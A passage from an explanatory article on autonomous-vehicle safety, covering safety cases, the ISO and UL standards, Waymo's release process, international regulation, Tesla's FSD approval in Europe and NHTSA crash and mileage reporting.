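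If cars are 10% safer per mile, the second premise fails when travel grows by more than 11%. In the example based on Taiebat and colleagues' estimates, travel grows by 23%, so deaths would rise by about 11% (0.9 × 1.23 ≈ 1.11).

The evidence for the third is mixed. Waymo's newest miles look about as safe as its older ones, which is good but doesn't show rapid improvement. Its first school-bus update didn't stop its cars from passing school buses illegally.

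Losing the public's trust early on could lead to more deaths than the first self-driving cars prevent. If 39,254 people die on American roads in a year, cars that are 10% safer and do a fifth of the driving would save about 785 lives a year, or 7,850 over ten years. Suppose the cars later become 90% safer, but early crashes have scared people so much that the cars do 30% of the driving instead of 60%. About 10,600 more people would then die in a single year. By the same calculation, introducing the much safer cars a year sooner would save more lives than a decade of slightly safer ones.

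Kalra and Groves make a good case against demanding near-perfection, but they don't show that a company should put cars everywhere based on a 10% improvement that it can't prove. Releasing cars gradually keeps most of the benefit, if enough data is public for the release to be stopped should the premises turn out to be false. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would pass even the 75% threshold, so the dispute now matters mainly for its newer competitors.

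### A small safety case

A company that can't prove its crash rate in advance can still explain why it believes the car is safe by writing a safety case, which breaks a claim into parts and gives evidence for each. In this invented example, the claim is that a driverless taxi will stay stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals turn off.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
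| The car detects the bus and its signals | 3,000 varied tests without a miss | The tests may leave out an unusual angle or a broken lamp |
| The car waits until the signals go off | Simulated stops with the new software | Few examples of a driver switching the signals back on |
| A remote assistant can't release the car by mistake | Software refuses the release while the car detects the signals | No protection if the car has missed the signals too |

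The 3,000 tests show only, with 95% confidence, that the car fails less than about once in 1,000 stops, by the same calculation as for a fleet with no deaths. If the fleet meets 200 stopped buses a day, it could still fail about once every five days. The company would have to test more, or keep its taxis away from school buses until it had.

When the argument is written down, a reviewer can check it for missing rows. Without the third row, this case would not have covered the remote assistant's error that sent a real Waymo past a bus in Austin. But the company usually writes the case itself and wants it to succeed, so an outside reviewer is valuable.

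### The standards, and why nobody can check a network line by line

Four documents help engineers decide what such a case should cover. ISO is the international standards body, and UL is an American safety organisation.

| Document | What it adds | Example of a danger |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Methods for controlling faults in electronics and software | A camera cable breaks |
| ISO 21448 | Dangers that arise when nothing is broken, including foreseeable misuse | Low sun dazzles a working camera |
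| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their training data | The training data contain too few articulated buses |
| UL 4600 | A guide to building and reviewing the whole safety case for a vehicle without a driver | Nobody has planned for a passenger who leaves a door open |

ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, comes from ordinary carmaking. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how easily the driver could keep control. In a driverless taxi nobody can take control, so hazards that were tolerable in an ordinary car may need much stronger protection. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still have to argue about what the maximum should be.

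The traditional methods suit code that people write. An engineer can trace a requirement such as "brake if the gap is under 12 metres" to particular lines, read them and test each branch. The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the network drives well or badly. How well it drives depends on millions of weights, none of which stands for "stop for cyclists". That requirement is also incomplete, because nobody can write down every arrangement of pixels that shows a cyclist.

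Engineers can't test every possible input. For a colour image of a million pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images is 256^3,000,000, which has more than seven million digits. Retraining may change every weight, so evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing samples of the system's behaviour, controlling the training data, and using simpler software that can reject a bad path.

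### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published papers on how it decides that new software is ready. It considers dangers from the car's design, from how it drives and from daily operations such as remote assistance, and sets criteria for judging them. Engineers then gather evidence from hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and public roads. The predicted collision rate is only one of the criteria, so one dangerous behaviour can hold back a release even if that rate is low. Senior staff weigh the results and decide whether to release the software, and Waymo continues to monitor it in service.

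This procedure is sensible, and it addresses the weakness of using miles driven by old software as evidence that new software is safe. But Waymo chooses the criteria, collects the evidence and makes the decision. Outsiders can't see how close a release came to failing. Waymo returned to freeways before it had a lasting fix for closed lanes, which suggests that the criteria or the judgement was too lenient.

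### Approval before the road, or correction afterwards

Governments differ in how much of this they want to see before a car carries the public.

| Place | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | The company certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards, which don't test how well software drives | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| California | The company needs state permits for driverless testing, deployment and passenger service | The state can restrict or suspend the permits |
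| Great Britain (framework not yet complete) | Type approval, then authorisation that the car can drive safely and legally | Annual monitoring, sanctions and independent investigations |
| European Union | A national authority tests and approves the type of vehicle | Reports to the authority, which can impose measures |
| China | National approval for car models, local permits for driverless taxis | Regulators can demand changes or withdraw permission |

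California can restrict driverless cars after deployment, and did so when it barred Waymo from freeways. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, as there is no driver to fine. The federal government can order a recall, but it doesn't examine a safety case before a company puts its cars on the road. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) states the federal aim of replacing an "onerous patchwork" of state rules. Replacing those rules without adding a federal check before deployment would remove the main check that American passengers have.

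The British system will have more stages, but companies can't use it yet. The Act became law on May 20, 2024, and the consultation on the safety principles closed on September 9, 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The government still had to consult on the details of authorisation.

Britain wants its rules to match a planned United Nations regulation on automated driving. The regulation would require manufacturers to present a structured safety case, show that they have a system for managing safety, and let authorities assess their test methods. The cars would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. In June 2026 the British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

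China began a national pilot program in 2023 to approve Level 3 and Level 4 cars. In December 2025 it gave the first permits for Level 3 models, limited to certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. Cities license driverless taxis in stages, usually starting with a safety operator on board.

### Does a learned driver need different rules?

Europe's most contested decision concerns a supervised system, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches. UN Regulation 171 covers such systems, but Tesla argues that a learned network can't fit rules written for hand-programmed ones. It therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe.

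Tesla asked for five exemptions. Two would let the car start manoeuvres and skip reminders to hold the wheel, on highways and other roads, as long as a camera can monitor the driver. A third would let it start a manoeuvre even after warning an inattentive driver. The last two would allow harder cornering and speeds above the limit.

These requests don't support Tesla's argument very well, because they are about what the car does and not how its software works. Sideways acceleration in a bend is

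*a* = *v*²/*r*

where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius of the bend. On a bend of 50 metres, a limit of 3 metres per second squared means a maximum of about 12 metres per second, or 27 mph. An inspector can measure that in any car, and a few lines of ordinary code can enforce it on a network's output. Tesla is right that rules can't specify a network's internal steps, and a rule may also be badly chosen. But that is a reason to regulate behaviour, which is what these limits do.

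*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, RDW approved Tesla's concession on speed, which limits the system in Europe to 10% above the speed limit instead of 50%. A car going 50% over the limit has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit, compared with 1.21 times at 10% over.

Tesla had defended the higher speeds with 708 European samples in which the system exceeded the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, it went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. That shows the system keeps up with other drivers who are speeding, but not that its speed was safe for a pedestrian.

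### The European decision so far

RDW approved the system for Dutch roads on April 10, 2026 (The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026)). The assessment took more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs itself, on tracks and public roads, and reviewed Tesla's data and statistics. RDW now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual yearly ones.

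This is a much closer inspection than American regulators make before a system goes on sale, but RDW's conclusion is narrower than the claims in Tesla's advertising. In April, RDW called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems" (quoted in Juurikas, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) officially approved in Netherlands*). After a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, RDW wrote "at least as safe as" instead of "safer than". Neither statement compares the system with a person driving unaided. RDW also warns that the American and European versions of the system are not comparable (RDW's *Explanation of European type approval Tesla with provisional validity in the Netherlands*), which weakens Tesla's argument from its North American crash rates.

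By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents", a term RDW doesn't define. At the North American rate of major collisions with the system on, they would have had about three over that distance, with a 5% chance of having none. Either these cars did better than those in North America or RDW counts only some crashes.

Other governments have been slower to agree. At a committee meeting in Brussels on May 5, Nordic officials asked about speeding, winter driving and the product's name, and the committee did not vote (EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026)). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the next meeting had moved from December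 1 to December 15. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), from a road-safety group in Brussels, says a vote is possible then, so the application was still undecided in early December.

Prior (2026) reports in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that 12 countries had approved the system nationally by late November. The title makes approval sound closer than it is, because those countries have only about 29% of the EU's population. Germany, which favours approval, would bring the share to about 47%. France and Sweden have held back because the system can exceed speed limits. In Europe, Tesla has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving, which partly addresses the complaint about its name.

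### Who should see the mileage?

In the United States, most of the checking happens after deployment and depends heavily on what companies report. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in July 2026 that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

A month earlier, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal had asked NHTSA, in a letter from Markey's office, to make companies disclose their mileage, fleet size, road types, operating conditions and the methods behind any public safety claim. They also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, such as blocking an ambulance, stopping suddenly, breaking a traffic law or passing a school bus. They asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact its crash details.

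NHTSA had already explained its position in May, in its response to comments on renewing the Standing General Order. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and says it did not design the order to compare companies. It declined to require reports of mileage or near misses because they would change the order's focus and increase the reporting burden, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also rejected independent verification of the reports, partly because that would delay them. The senators replied that this position "confirms the problem", since companies advertise safety statistics that the regulator lacks the data to check.

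NHTSA is right that a single crash can expose a defect even without mileage data. But an early warning also depends on noticing a rise in the crash rate, which requires mileage as well as a crash count. If a company's crashes triple in three months, the cause could be worse software or a fleet three times as large.

Reporting mileage looks like a small burden. NHTSA estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, and allows two hours for each crash report. If all 106 companies named in the order spent another two hours a month on a mileage report, that would add 2,544 hours a year, leaving the total far below the earlier estimate. Dividing the miles by road type and software version would take longer, although companies that track their fleets closely should already have much of this information.

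Near misses are harder to report, because companies would have to agree on what counts as one, and a company that looked for them carefully would seem less safe than one that didn't. Passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance is much easier to define. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and it could require companies to report these events, but not every near miss.
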